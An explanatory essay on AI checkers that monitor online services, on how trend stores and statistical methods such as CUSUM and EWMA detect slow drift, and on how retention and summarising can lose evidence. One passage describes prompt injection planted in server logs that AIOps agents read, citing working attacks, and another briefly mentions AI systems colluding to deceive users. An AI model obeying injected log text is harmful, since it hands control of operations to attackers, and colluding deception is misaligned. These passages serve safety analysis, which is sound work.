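# Giving memoryless AI checkers access to stored logs and trends

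## Bounded checkers, memory and slow drift

Companies that run websites, databases and other online services now use AI systems to check them. In the simplest design, a checker starts up, reads some measurements, gives a verdict and shuts down, keeping nothing for the next run. This appeals to people who worry about AI safety, because a system that stops every night has little chance to build up long-term plans. However, a fault that grows slowly can look harmless in each separate check. One remedy is to let the checker read logs and databases of past measurements that other software maintains. This gives the checker access to the past again, so it matters how much the access helps and how it affects the safety of the original design.

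### Sixty-one passes and a crash

A hypothetical example shows the weakness. At three o'clock every night, an AI checker inspects the program that handles orders for an online shop. Its only rule about memory use is to report a problem if usage is above 80 percent. The program has a small leak, meaning that it fails to release some of the memory it takes, so usage rises by half a percentage point a day. Usage is 50 percent on the first night and 65 percent on the thirty-first, and the program passes both times. On the sixty-first night usage is exactly 80 percent, which is not above the limit, so the program passes again. That afternoon, daytime traffic adds its usual 20 percentage points, memory runs out and the shop stops taking orders.

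All sixty-one verdicts were correct under the checker's rule, but anyone who plotted the readings together would have seen a straight line rising toward the limit.

Microsoft's *Scheduled tasks* includes a similar rule in a sample prompt for a daily health check. The document is part of the manual for Azure SRE Agent, an AI product for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The prompt tells the agent to report any application with restarts in the last 24 hours, memory usage above 80 percent or error rates above 1 percent, and to compare current error rates with last week's average. Extending that comparison to memory would do little for the shop. The nightly reading would be two points above the average of the previous seven nights on the eighth night and still two points above it on the sixty-first, so a rule that allowed a two-point difference would keep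 allowing it until the crash.

Slow drift is a change like this one, so gradual that no single reading or short window looks abnormal. The shop's checker is a memoryless checker, meaning an AI system that inspects something in separate runs and keeps no internal state from one run to the next. The model inside the checker still has everything it learned in training and may be very good at diagnosing leaks, but it has no access to last night's run.

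The company itself probably keeps past readings. Engineers call the records that a running system makes about itself telemetry. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, sorts these into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a list of separate events, such as a failed payment at 14:03. A metric is a number measured repeatedly over time, such as memory usage every minute. A trace follows one request through the system, such as an order going from the web page to the payment service to the warehouse. Ordinary monitoring tools collect and store all this and let people query it. A trend store is a database of this sort that sits outside the checker and holds measurements over time, either raw or summarised. The shop's sixty-one readings may well have been in a trend store all along, but the checker had never queried it.

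### Services that finish, and upkeep that does not

Much of the argument for building checkers that forget comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that highly capable AI need not be one agent pursuing its own goals in the world, and could instead be a large collection of services. Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, and says that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Some services would still be agents in the ordinary sense. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler gave the example of self-driving cars, which plan and make decisions, but argued that such agents would pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals.

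A bounded task has a set end, limited time and resources, a limited range of actions, and a success test that applies only to that run. Machine translation is the model case, since the system translates the text it is given and then stops. A better translator may need to know a great deal of chemistry or history, but that knowledge doesn't extend the task beyond the given text.

Upkeep is hard to treat as a bounded task because the work of keeping a shop online never ends. The natural solution is to divide it into inspections that do end, and Drexler does this when he counts monitoring the quality of a service among the tasks that are bounded in scope and duration. His description is right for a single inspection. If a checker is asked whether memory is above 80 percent tonight, its task is finished once it answers.

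The shop's owner wanted two months of uninterrupted business, but sixty-one successful inspections did not ensure it. Each run could pass its own test while that larger purpose was failing, because each run had information about only part of the two months. More intelligence within a run would not have helped. A brilliant engineer who saw one reading of 65 percent, and didn't know the previous day's, would also have passed the program.

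Against this weakness stand the benefits that people claim for bounded runs. In plain words, and before any test of them, they are these:

- Each run ends. If something goes wrong inside it, the trouble has until the time limit to develop, and then someone or something has to start a new run.
- The run has only the resources and actions that its designers grant it. Drexler notes that a system cannot perform a task that depends on information it lacks, and cannot pass such information on to other systems either, however it encodes its messages.
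- Success is local. Google's translation system, in Drexler's example, has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and a checker likewise needs no goal beyond tonight's verdict.
- No plan carries over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that agents with many different long-term goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Drexler answers that in a task of limited scope and duration such pursuits bring no net benefit and waste effort. He also expects fixed, memory-free systems to make "history-blind" decisions, one at a time, which makes it harder for several of them to collude in deceiving the people who use them.
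- Engineers can replay the run. If no hidden state is left over from earlier nights, then the same software with the same input should behave in much the same way, and an engineer who doubts a verdict can go back and watch how the checker reached it.

### What starts a checker

Systems close to this description are already on the market, in a field called AIOps (AI for IT operations). An AIOps agent is a language-model agent that reads telemetry to find, explain or repair faults in computer systems. Pasquini and colleagues describe how such an agent generally works. Once activated, it queries the telemetry over several rounds, following up what it finds, and when it is confident enough it submits a diagnosis and perhaps a repair. A human operator may carry out the repair, or another agent may do so directly on the machine.

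An alert, a ticket or a clock can activate the checker. Monitoring software sends an alert when the data break a rule, for example when a web server returns too many errors within a few minutes. A ticket is an entry in a system for tracking incidents. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes an agent that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells to its customers. A ticket in the ServiceNow tracking system or an alarm from the monitoring tool Grafana can start an investigation by this agent, and staff can also start one by hand. A clock starts the checker every hour or every night, whether or not anything has happened.

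This difference matters a great deal for slow drift, because alerts and tickets both depend on a rule or person having already detected a problem, and in the shop nobody notices anything until the crash. AWS's *Are we ready to open the lines* describes a contact-centre team in the same position. Their incident-triggered tool could not help with a failure that "never raised an incident until it was already too late". The team considered having a duty manager look at four dashboards every morning, or writing their own scheduled program, before choosing a scheduled AI agent.

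Scheduled checks cost money, and most of them find nothing. In *3 Ways to Get More from Azure SRE Agent*, a post on a Microsoft blog, dchelupati (2026) calculates that a task on a two-minute timer runs 720 times a day. The post recommends a thorough hourly check instead, and no timer at all wherever the source system can send a signal. This saves money, but drift triggers no signal until there is a rule to detect it.

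Two current products come close to the memoryless checker. AWS (2026) announced on 15 June that customers of its DevOps Agent could write their own agents and run them on a schedule. One of its examples is an agent that reviews the past 24 hours of logs and flags anomalies. That is almost exactly the shop's checker, and the shop's leak amounts to half a percentage point over 24 hours. According to AWS's *Quotas*, a run of a custom agent times out after one hour, an agent can have only one run going at a time, and customers cannot get either limit raised. According to AWS's *Executing custom agents*, an operator can cancel a run midway, although an action already in progress may still complete, and the system records each of the agent's tool calls and its result. AWS also offers replay for its investigations, though apparently not yet for custom agents. AWS's *Document history* dates the replay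 instructions to 16 November 2026.

Memory is optional in these agents. Customers can attach "memory stores" (collections of notes) to a custom agent, a feature that AWS's *What's new* dates to 27 August 2026. The agent reads and writes only the stores attached to it, so an agent with none has no notes from last night to consult.

Microsoft's default is the opposite. Every run of a scheduled task joins the same conversation, and the agent reads the whole conversation before it starts work. As dchelupati explains, an hourly task adds 24 exchanges a day, so after a week the agent reads well over a hundred old ones each time. A setting called "New chat thread for each run" starts a new conversation for every run. dchelupati recommends it because it saves money, and doesn't mention safety. A company may therefore end up with something like a memoryless checker only because it wanted to cut costs.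 Even then, the agent can use a separate memory feature, which Microsoft promotes as a way to capture patterns over time, so starting a new conversation doesn't by itself make the agent memoryless.

### Memory outside the checker

The proposal is to leave the checker memoryless and keep the measurements in a separate trend store. Each run reads what it needs from the store, gives its verdict and ends, and the next run starts with no memory of it. In the shop, the run on the twentieth night would find a series that had climbed steadily from 50 percent to 59.5 percent. It could add the 20 points of daytime traffic, extend the line and warn that the program had about six weeks left.

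Drexler's account allows this arrangement. He observes that physical memory is a distinct component in digital systems, so performing an episode of work can be cleanly separated from learning cumulatively from many episodes. He also lists aggregating data across tasks as a bounded task, so one service can accumulate the record and another can inspect it. A checker that reads the store is still memory-free, because it retains nothing itself, but it is no longer history-blind, so it loses one of the two properties that Drexler's argument about collusion used.

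Vendors already sell versions of the idea. Microsoft says its agent will notice error rates that rise 15 percent from one day to the next while still below the alert threshold, or storage that will hit its quota in three days at the current rate of growth. These are illustrations from a product manual, given without detection rates, and they are fairly easy cases. An error rate that grows 15 percent a day doubles in five days, much faster than the shop's leak. AWS's memory stores instead hold written notes, which AWS calls "synthesized context". A note that the order program usually runs at about 60 percent is useful, but it can't replace sixty readings, and if an earlier run of the checker wrote the note, it may repeat that run's mistake.

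The shop example makes detecting slow drift from stored logs look easier than it is. The shop's memory usage rises in a straight line, but real readings vary from hour to hour by far more than half a point. The checker has to distinguish a trend from this variation without raising frequent false alarms. The stored logs must also contain the right measurements and go back far enough.

The claimed benefits of bounded runs were based on systems that start with a clean slate, so each needs to be re-examined if every run begins by reading about the past. Reading a stored record also creates a security risk, because other people may be able to write to it. Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction or as authority, although it should be data. An attacker can plant this text in a web page or database that the model will later read. Logs can be used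 in the same way, because a web server may record the address that a visitor requests, and a visitor can request any address. Pasquini and colleagues built working attacks of this kind on AIOps agents. A memoryless checker would lose the injected text when the run ended, but if the text is in the stored record, the next run will read it again.

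## What one reading misses and a stored record shows

Factories had the shop's problem long before AI checkers existed. A drill wears down slowly, so an inspector who measures one hole at a time sees only sizes that look normal. In the twentieth century, statisticians developed simple methods for detecting such gradual changes. These methods also let us calculate how much a checker loses by looking only at the latest reading.

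### Testing the latest reading

The oldest of these methods is the Shewhart chart, named after the statistician Walter Shewhart. An engineer collects readings while the process is healthy and calculates their average and standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. The engineer then sets limits three standard deviations above and below the average, and any later reading outside them raises an alarm. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards agency, notes that the decision depends only on the most recent measurement and on limits estimated from historical data.

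A Shewhart chart is therefore a memoryless checker with a numerical rule, and the shop's checker is nearly a Shewhart chart. Suppose the nightly memory readings scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The healthy level was 50 percent, so the 80 percent limit is three standard deviations above it.

Statisticians compare detectors by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. For a Shewhart chart it equals 1/p, where p is the chance that any one reading falls outside the limits. If the scatter follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), p is 0.0027 for a healthy process, which gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. If the true level then rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away, p rises to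 about 0.023, and the average run length falls to 44, which is more than six weeks of nightly checks. A rise of half a standard deviation takes 155 readings to detect on average, or about five months.

The chart is slow because one reading is weak evidence of a small change. About 16 percent of healthy readings are at least one standard deviation above normal. But twenty independent readings that average one standard deviation above normal are strong evidence, because the average of twenty readings varies less than a quarter as much as a single reading. A healthy process would produce an average that high only a few times in a million. A checker that looks at each reading separately would still pass nearly all twenty.

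Engineers sometimes add rules about patterns, such as an alarm when many readings in a row fall on the same side of the average. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that these rules also make false alarms much more frequent. A checker needs access to earlier readings to apply them.

### Adding up small deviations

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of deviations beyond an allowance and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

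Let x_t be reading number t and μ the healthy level, with everything measured in standard deviations. The simplest total is the sum of the deviations x_t − μ. While the process is healthy, the positive and negative deviations roughly cancel. After the level rises by δ, the total grows by about δ with every reading.

But this total wanders by chance even while the process is healthy. Its typical distance from zero is 10 after 100 healthy readings and 100 after 10,000, so any fixed limit will eventually give a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate won't be steady. Page's remedy amounts to subtracting an allowance k from each deviation. The total then tends to fall by k per reading while the process is healthy, but a rise larger than k still pushes it up.

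That creates a new difficulty. With an allowance of 0.5, a hundred healthy nights would take the total down to about −50, and a real fault would have to make up all of this before anyone heard about it. So the total goes back to zero whenever it would become negative:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k), starting from S_0 = 0

The alarm comes when S_t exceeds a limit h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

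The allowance also has a more principled justification. For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of how much more likely a reading is after a rise of δ than before it is δ(x_t − μ − δ/2). Adding up this evidence gives the CUSUM with k = δ/2, apart from a constant factor. Bourazas's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), give the same rule and mention 0.5 as a common default, which suits a rise of one standard deviation. NIST cites a rule of thumb that h should be around 4 or 5. The return to zero also makes sense, because S_t is the total evidence for the best-supported starting date of a change, or zero if no starting date is supported.

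*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 15 simulated readings. The first seven come from a process with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and the mean then rises by about 1.3 standard deviations for the remaining eight. No reading falls outside the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. The CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, is 0.14 just before the change. It then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing h and raising an alarm on the fifth reading after the change.

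NIST's worked example shows the opposite case, with readings that jump by about five standard deviations at the thirteenth. The CUSUM gives its alarm at the fourteenth reading, while a Shewhart chart would have given one at the thirteenth. When the change is that large, a single reading is enough evidence, and the CUSUM's allowance and limit only delay the alarm.

Another way to use past readings is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which NIST credits to Roberts in 1959:

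z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1), starting from z_0 = μ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, tonight's reading counts for 20 percent of the average, last night's for 16 percent, the one before for 12.8 percent, and so on. The average scatters a third as widely as single readings, so the limits can be about one standard deviation from the healthy level instead of three. With λ = 1, the earlier readings drop out and the EWMA becomes a Shewhart chart.

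The textbook chapter gives average run lengths for all three, with each chart set up to detect both rises and falls:

| True shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and EWMA charts, which use old readings as well as the latest one, detect small shifts about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The gain can be smaller in short production runs, where few readings accumulate. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) covers such runs. When the two variables had equal and fairly large relative scatter, an EWMA chart cut the average time to detect shifts of 1 to 5 percent by roughly 15 to 40 percent compared with a Shewhart chart. For shifts of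 10 percent or more, the two charts were equivalent.

Page wanted a scheme that worked well and was easy to use, and the proof that it was optimal came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that are asymptotically optimal. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that Lorden compared rules with the same average time between false alarms and judged each by its worst-case delay. The CUSUM's delay approached the best possible as false alarms became rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal. These proofs assume independent readings and a sudden change between two known distributions. A leak grows gradually, so the CUSUM isn't guaranteed to be optimal for detecting one, though it still works reasonably well.

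### Four checkers and one leak

The shop's leak adds half a percentage point a day. The noise in the nightly readings has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the true level rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day. We assume that the noise is normal and independent from night to night, that the designers know the healthy level, and that on day t the true level is 0.05t standard deviations above it. Without the noise, memory usage reaches 80 percent on day 60, as in the original story.

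Four checkers look for the leak. The first compares tonight's reading with last night's. The second compares it with the mean of the previous seven nights, similar to the weekly comparison in Microsoft's sample prompt. The third compares it with the healthy level, as the shop's 80 percent rule does. The fourth tests the whole record for an upward linear trend. Each raises an alarm when its result exceeds three times its own standard deviation.

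The rising-line test needs a formula. Later readings contain more of the drift, so the test multiplies each deviation by its day number before adding them up: R = 1(x_1 − μ) + 2(x_2 − μ) + … + t(x_t − μ). After 22 days the squares of the day numbers add up to 3,795. The drift contributes 0.05 × 3,795, or about 190, to R on average, and the noise in R has a standard deviation of √3,795, or about 61.6. Dividing one by the other gives 3.08. The four checkers compare like this on day 22:

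| Tonight's comparison | Expected result | Standard deviation | Ratio | Chance of an alarm that night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With last night | 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.04 | 0.15% |
| With the previous seven nights | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.25% |
| With the healthy level | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.9% |
| Whole record, for a rising line | 190 | 61.6 | 3.08 | 53% |

A healthy program would set off any of these checkers on about 0.13 percent of nights, so the comparison with last night is hardly better than raising alarms at random. It also never improves, with the same gap of 0.05 on day 2 and day 60. The gap in the seven-night comparison stays at 0.2 because the average it uses rises along with the leak. With a 0.25 percent chance of an alarm each night, that comparison would take more than a year on average to raise one.

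As the leak grows, the fixed limit's chance of having raised at least one alarm rises to about one in five by day 22 and one half by day 31. That is better than in the original story, where the same rule never raised an alarm, because random scatter now sometimes carries a reading over the limit early. But an operator who sees 81 percent one night and 62 percent the next may well dismiss the alarm as a blip. The rising-line test has a better than even chance of having raised an alarm by day 22, more than five weeks before day 60. Even if it runs every night, it raises false alarms no more often over those 22 nights than the fixed limit does, because its successive results overlap heavily.

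A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would do about as well. On readings without noise, it would start to climb on day 11 and pass its limit on day 24. Noise tends to make it pass the limit sooner, because the sum can't fall below zero, which limits its downward swings but not its upward ones.

More history doesn't always make a checker better. In the table, the seven-night checker reads seven earlier nights but does much worse than the fixed limit, which reads none and uses only the healthy level. The difference lies in the baseline, the reference level with which a checker compares new readings. The fixed limit uses a fixed baseline, which the designers set once, while the seven-night checker uses a moving baseline, which it re-estimates from recent data. If the seven-night checker instead compared the average of the latest seven readings on day 22 with the healthy level, the expected difference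 would be 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.38, a ratio of 2.5. Seven readings are nearly enough to find this leak if the checker compares them with a fixed baseline.

The example favors the rising-line test by assuming that the designers know the healthy level of memory usage. If the checker has to estimate that level from the same 22 readings, the expected ratio drops from 3.1 to 1.5 and doesn't pass 3 until day 36, so a reliable figure for the healthy level brings the warning two weeks earlier. The example also assumes that the drift is known to have begun on day 1. In practice a leak may begin after months of healthy operation. The checker then has to test many possible starting dates, which makes random variation more likely to look like a trend, so the limit has to be higher.

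### Where the memory has to be

The CUSUM requires little memory. To calculate and test tonight's S_t, a program needs tonight's reading, the settings μ, k and h, and one number from the past, S_(t−1). A program that runs continuously can keep that number in its own memory.

A memoryless checker can't keep a running sum between readings, but it can rebuild the sum from a trend store. It starts from zero at the first stored reading, applies the formula once for each later reading, compares the result with the threshold h and stops. The result is the same sum that a continuously running program would have reached from those readings. A computer can do this for ten thousand readings in a fraction of a second, and a language model can call an ordinary program to do the arithmetic. The memory needed to detect slow drift can therefore be in the trend store rather than in the checker.

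Designers could also save S_t in the store after each run, so that the next run need not start over. This saves very little work, and because later runs would then read the checker's own output, a mistake in one night's sum would carry over to the next. Rebuilding the sum from the original readings avoids this, and it lets the designers change the allowance later or test for a rising line instead. However, the readings must still exist. If the store has deleted the early ones, a sum that starts from zero partway through will be either correct or too low, so the alarm may come late.

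The healthy level is also a form of memory, because a prompt that includes the normal usage of 50 percent gives the checker information about months it never inspected. This is why the fixed limit, which seems to use no history, beats two checkers that read part of the record.

*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) studies a case in which a system can keep only a little information anywhere. All the readings come from one of two known distributions, and a program has to decide which. After each reading, the program updates its memory, which can be in only m different states, and it bases its decision on that state alone. The rule for updating can't change over time. Hellman and Cover calculated the exact lowest long-run error rate that any such program can approach.

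For two equally likely possibilities, it simplifies to

lowest error rate = 1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

where γ measures how strongly a single reading can distinguish them. To find it, divide the strongest evidence that one reading can give for the fault by the evidence that the most reassuring reading gives. Suppose that a crude pass-or-fail test fails on 10 percent of nights for a healthy program and on 20 percent for a leaking one. A failure is twice as likely with the leak, and a pass is 0.8/0.9 times as likely, so γ = 2.25.

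A checker that goes by tonight's result alone will be wrong 45 percent of the time. With the best use of two memory states the error is 40 percent, and with five it is 16.5 percent. More readings can't lower these error rates, because with so few states the program has to keep discarding information from earlier readings. If the full record is kept, the error approaches zero as readings accumulate.

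The floor also falls quickly as memory grows. Sixteen states, which fit in four bits, bring it down to about 0.23 percent. At least in a problem this simple, having no memory is much worse than having just four bits.

Applying the theorem takes some care because the best programs in Hellman and Cover's result make some of their updates at random. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz show in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that programs without randomness can need many more states. They also show that the number of states depends heavily on what a program stores. Storing sixty pass-or-fail results in order takes 2^60 states, about a billion billion. A program that only has to detect whether the number of failures reached some threshold can count them, which takes fewer than 3,600 states.

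Berg and colleagues also mention an exception. If the updating rule can change over time, four states are enough to bring the error toward zero, but the program then needs unlimited memory to track the time. Similarly, a checker that consults a calendar to learn that it is day 22 is using memory outside itself.

For the shop's normally distributed readings, the theorem gives an error floor of zero with only two states. Normal distributions allow readings of any size, and a sufficiently extreme one is almost conclusive, so a program could ignore all the others and wait for it, but the shop would crash long before it arrived. The theorem concerns error in the very long run, and a checker with sixty nights needs to use the ordinary readings too.

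### What real telemetry does to these figures

All of these methods detect changes more slowly when they are set to raise fewer false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee approximate the CUSUM's delay when false alarms are rare. For a sudden rise of δ standard deviations in normally distributed readings, the delay is about 2 ln(T)/δ² readings, where T is the average number of readings between false alarms and the CUSUM's allowance is set for a rise of that size. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five readings to the delay if the rise is one standard deviation, 18 if it is half of one, and 460 if it is a tenth. In their own example, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation is invisible in a plot of the data, and a related method takes about 500 readings to detect it, which would be well over a year for a nightly checker.

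Balancing false alarms against detection delay gets harder when a checker watches many metrics. An average of 465 readings between false alarms may be acceptable for one nightly series, but a company with a thousand such series would get about two false alarms every night. To get down to one a month in total, each series would need to average about 30,000 nights between false alarms. By the same approximation, this would raise the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from about 10 readings to about 19. That increase is tolerable, but for drifts as slow as the shop's leak, the extra delay could use up much of the warning time.

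Hourly checks would collect 500 readings in only three weeks, but they would help less than the calculations suggest. The calculations assume that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the last, and memory usage at 3:00 is a very good guide to memory usage at 4:00. Correlated noise produces long runs on one side of the average even when there is no fault, and a CUSUM or a rising-line test is designed to detect such runs. Suppose that in the four-checker example each night's noise had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous night's, halving with each further night. The noise in the rising-line test on day 22 would then be about 1.65 times as large, and a healthy program would have a 3.5 percent chance of setting off the test that night instead of 0.13 percent. Designers can correct for correlation if they have enough healthy data to estimate it, but the evidence for the leak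 would still be weaker than it looked before the correction.

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes scoring each interaction with a deployed language model for something like reliability or safety, and using change-point alarms to monitor the scores over time. The same difficulty arises here, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts, so the scores depend on one another. Xie suggests looking for a change in how each score behaves given the ones before it. This is sounder, but it requires a model of how the scores normally depend on one another.

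Regular cycles cause more trouble. An online shop is busier at weekends and in December, so its memory usage may rise for weeks before Christmas without a leak. With a couple of months of readings, a checker can compare each Saturday with earlier ones. To tell a leak in November from the usual seasonal climb, it needs readings from at least the previous November, and preferably from several years.

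The baseline may also be wrong. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that the usual estimate of the standard deviation is too small about half the time, and in simulations it was more than 10 percent too small about one time in ten. A 10 percent underestimate would cut the Shewhart chart's average time between false alarms from 370 readings to 144. The chapter describes a correction that widens the limits enough to give 90 percent confidence in the intended false-alarm rate. In its example with 100 baseline readings, the EWMA limits widen from 2.94 to 3.38 times the average's standard deviation. A nightly checker would take more than three months to collect 100 readings, and NIST adds that the process has to be healthy during that time. If the leak is already there, the baseline will include part of it.

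Even a correct baseline goes out of date. The shop may install a new version of its order program that properly uses 60 percent of memory. A CUSUM with a healthy level of 50 percent will then raise an alarm within days and stay above its limit. Someone has to decide whether to reset the baseline. If the system resets it automatically from recent readings, it becomes a moving baseline and may absorb a slow leak, as the seven-night average did. If nobody resets it, the staff will learn to ignore the alarm. The statistics can show that memory usage has changed, but deciding whether the change is a fault takes other information, such as a record of what the company installed and when.

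## What a trend store keeps and what it loses

The calculations so far assume that the store holds every nightly reading since the leak began, all under one name and with one meaning, but a real store may not. Monitoring software takes a reading, labels it, stores it, later averages it with neighbouring readings and eventually deletes it. Each of these steps can remove evidence of slow drift.

### On the way into the store

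The shop's checker reads memory usage at three in the morning, when traffic is light. Suppose there is no leak, but the shop gains customers, and daytime memory usage rises over a year from 70 percent to 100. The nightly reading stays at 50 percent throughout. If the trend store holds only nightly readings, no analysis of them will find this drift.

Monitoring software also labels each reading, for example with the server it came from. Amazon's monitoring service CloudWatch treats each combination of labels as a separate metric, according to the AWS manual page *GetMetricStatistics*. If the shop moves to a new server every two weeks, the store will hold a year-long decline as twenty-six short series. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot inconsistent CloudWatch metric values* says that CloudWatch stops listing a server's metrics once the server has sent nothing for 14 days, although it keeps the data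 for up to 15 months. A checker that starts by listing the available metrics will find only the most recent servers.

Stored values can also change after a checker has used them. In an example from AWS, a service reports a value of 5 for 10:00, and an alarm uses it. Three minutes later the service sends two more values for 10:00, 4 and 3, and the stored average falls to 4. If an engineer repeats a check the next day, its input may therefore differ from the original run's.

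Other readings never arrive, and the gaps often aren't random. A server that has almost run out of memory may be too slow to answer the monitoring software, so the store loses the highest readings first. As a memory leak grows, more of these readings go missing, and the average of the rest can stay nearly flat.

Sometimes missing activity is the main symptom. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which traffic to a shop's inventory service fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. The service reported no errors because it received no requests. Two statistical methods that gave high scores only to rising metrics ranked its request count second to last among 373. This failure was sudden, but a service that lost its traffic over months would look just as healthy to anyone who watched only its errors.

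### Fifteen days of history

Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, deletes readings after 15 days unless the operator sets another limit, according to the *Storage* part of its manual. The shop's leak takes 60 days. Suppose again that the nightly readings scatter by 10 points, and that the checker tests for a rising line but has to estimate the starting level from the same readings. With 15 readings, the expected slope estimate is only 0.84 times its standard deviation, far below the 3 needed for an alarm. The ratio is still 0.84 on the fiftieth night, because each new reading replaces an old one. With all 60 readings, it would be 6.7.

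A fixed baseline makes up for much of this loss. On day 30 the checker can compare the average of its 15 stored readings with the healthy level of 50 percent. The expected difference is 11.5 points, more than four times the average's standard deviation.

The cost of storage doesn't justify a small company keeping so little. Prometheus stores each reading in one or two bytes, so a metric read every minute takes up about a megabyte a year, and a thousand such metrics take up about a gigabyte.

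Deleting old readings also limits how far back engineers can calculate a new metric. Suppose that on day 50 someone realises memory per order would be a better measure than memory alone. Prometheus can calculate it automatically from then on. A separate tool can fill in earlier values from the underlying readings, but Prometheus keeps those for only 15 days by default.

### A flat average and a worsening tail

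Many systems summarise old readings before deleting them. CloudWatch keeps one-minute data for 15 days, five-minute data for 63 days and hourly data for 455 days, or about 15 months. This does little harm in tracking the shop's leak, since hourly averages still show a steady climb and remove some of the noise. Fifteen months is also long enough to compare this November with the last one, but not with earlier ones.

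Thanos, a system that gives Prometheus longer storage, summarises in a similar way. According to Exoscale's *Retention & Downsampling*, Thanos creates five-minute summaries of data older than 40 hours and hourly summaries of data older than 10 days. Each summary keeps the minimum, maximum, sum and count. The raw data remain until the operator's retention rules delete them. Red Hat's *Add validation on Thanos compactor of retention flags* followed an outage in which a wrong retention setting made Thanos delete raw data before summarising them.

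Even correct summaries can hide a decline. Suppose that the shop receives 10,000 requests an hour. Over two months, its engineers make ordinary pages slightly faster while a fault makes the slowest requests much slower. Times are in milliseconds:

| In one hour | At the start | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ordinary requests | 100 each | 90 each |
| 99 slow requests | 1,000 each | 2,000 each |
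| 1 request that times out | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Count | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sum | 1,099,000 | 1,099,000 |
| Mean | 109.9 | 109.9 |
| Minimum | 100 | 90 |
| Maximum | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mean of the slowest 1 percent | 1,090 | 2,080 |

The slowest 1 percent of requests take almost twice as long as before, but the count, sum, mean and maximum are the same, and the minimum has improved. Once the individual times are gone, nobody can work out the last row from the others. Similarly, AWS says CloudWatch can't calculate percentiles from ready-made summaries that a company sends it, except in trivial cases such as a summary of a single value.

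The designers can avoid this by also storing the number of requests that took longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, that number rises from 1 to 100 an hour. Adding 24 hourly counts gives the correct daily count, whereas averaging 24 hourly percentiles generally doesn't give the daily percentile.

### When a metric changes its meaning

Counting requests this way requires choosing the limits well and then not changing them. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common names and formats for telemetry, changed its limits for the pauses in which a Java program clears out unused memory. Version 1.24.0 of its naming rules set them to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds, according to a copy of the change list published by Safety CLI. If pauses grew from 0.15 to 0.9 seconds, the counts wouldn't change, because both values fall between 0.1 and 1.

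The same version renamed the metric "jvm.memory.usage" to "jvm.memory.used". If the shop's order program is written in Java and adopts the new name on day 40, a query for the old name returns a series that stops that day, and a query for the new name returns one that starts then. The monitoring company Honeycomb notes that when only some services have adopted a new name, a measure of overall reliability covers only the services that use the name in the query.

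OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Schemas* describes a way for software to translate old telemetry names into new ones. Each batch of telemetry carries the version number of its naming rules, and a published file lists the renames between versions. The designers deliberately limited the file to a few common kinds of change, and it doesn't fully describe what each metric measures.

A change in what a metric measures is harder to notice when the metric keeps its name. If an update stops counting cached files as used memory and the reading drops by 8 points, the drop hides 16 days of the shop's leak. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that sensibly raises an alert when its quality score suddenly improves by 2 points, because a data error is more likely than a real improvement of that size.

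The measuring instrument may drift as well. A thermometer can slowly lose its calibration, and a language model that grades another system's answers can start grading differently. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a test for drift in the grading model. People grade a fixed set of items before monitoring starts, and the model grades the same items from time to time afterward. If the monitored system gets worse, the grades of its new answers fall but those of the fixed items don't. If the grader has changed, both sets of grades can change. The test requires some human grading and can only detect changes in the grader that affect the chosen items.

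### Fixed, moving and versioned baselines

Even with a perfect record, a checker needs to know which part of it shows normal behaviour. CloudWatch's anomaly detection has the weakness described in the last section, that a moving baseline can rise along with a leak. AWS says the model learns from up to two weeks of data and takes trends into account, so a steady climb can become part of the baseline. Customers can choose how fast the model adapts, but according to AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration*, faster adaptation makes it more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal.

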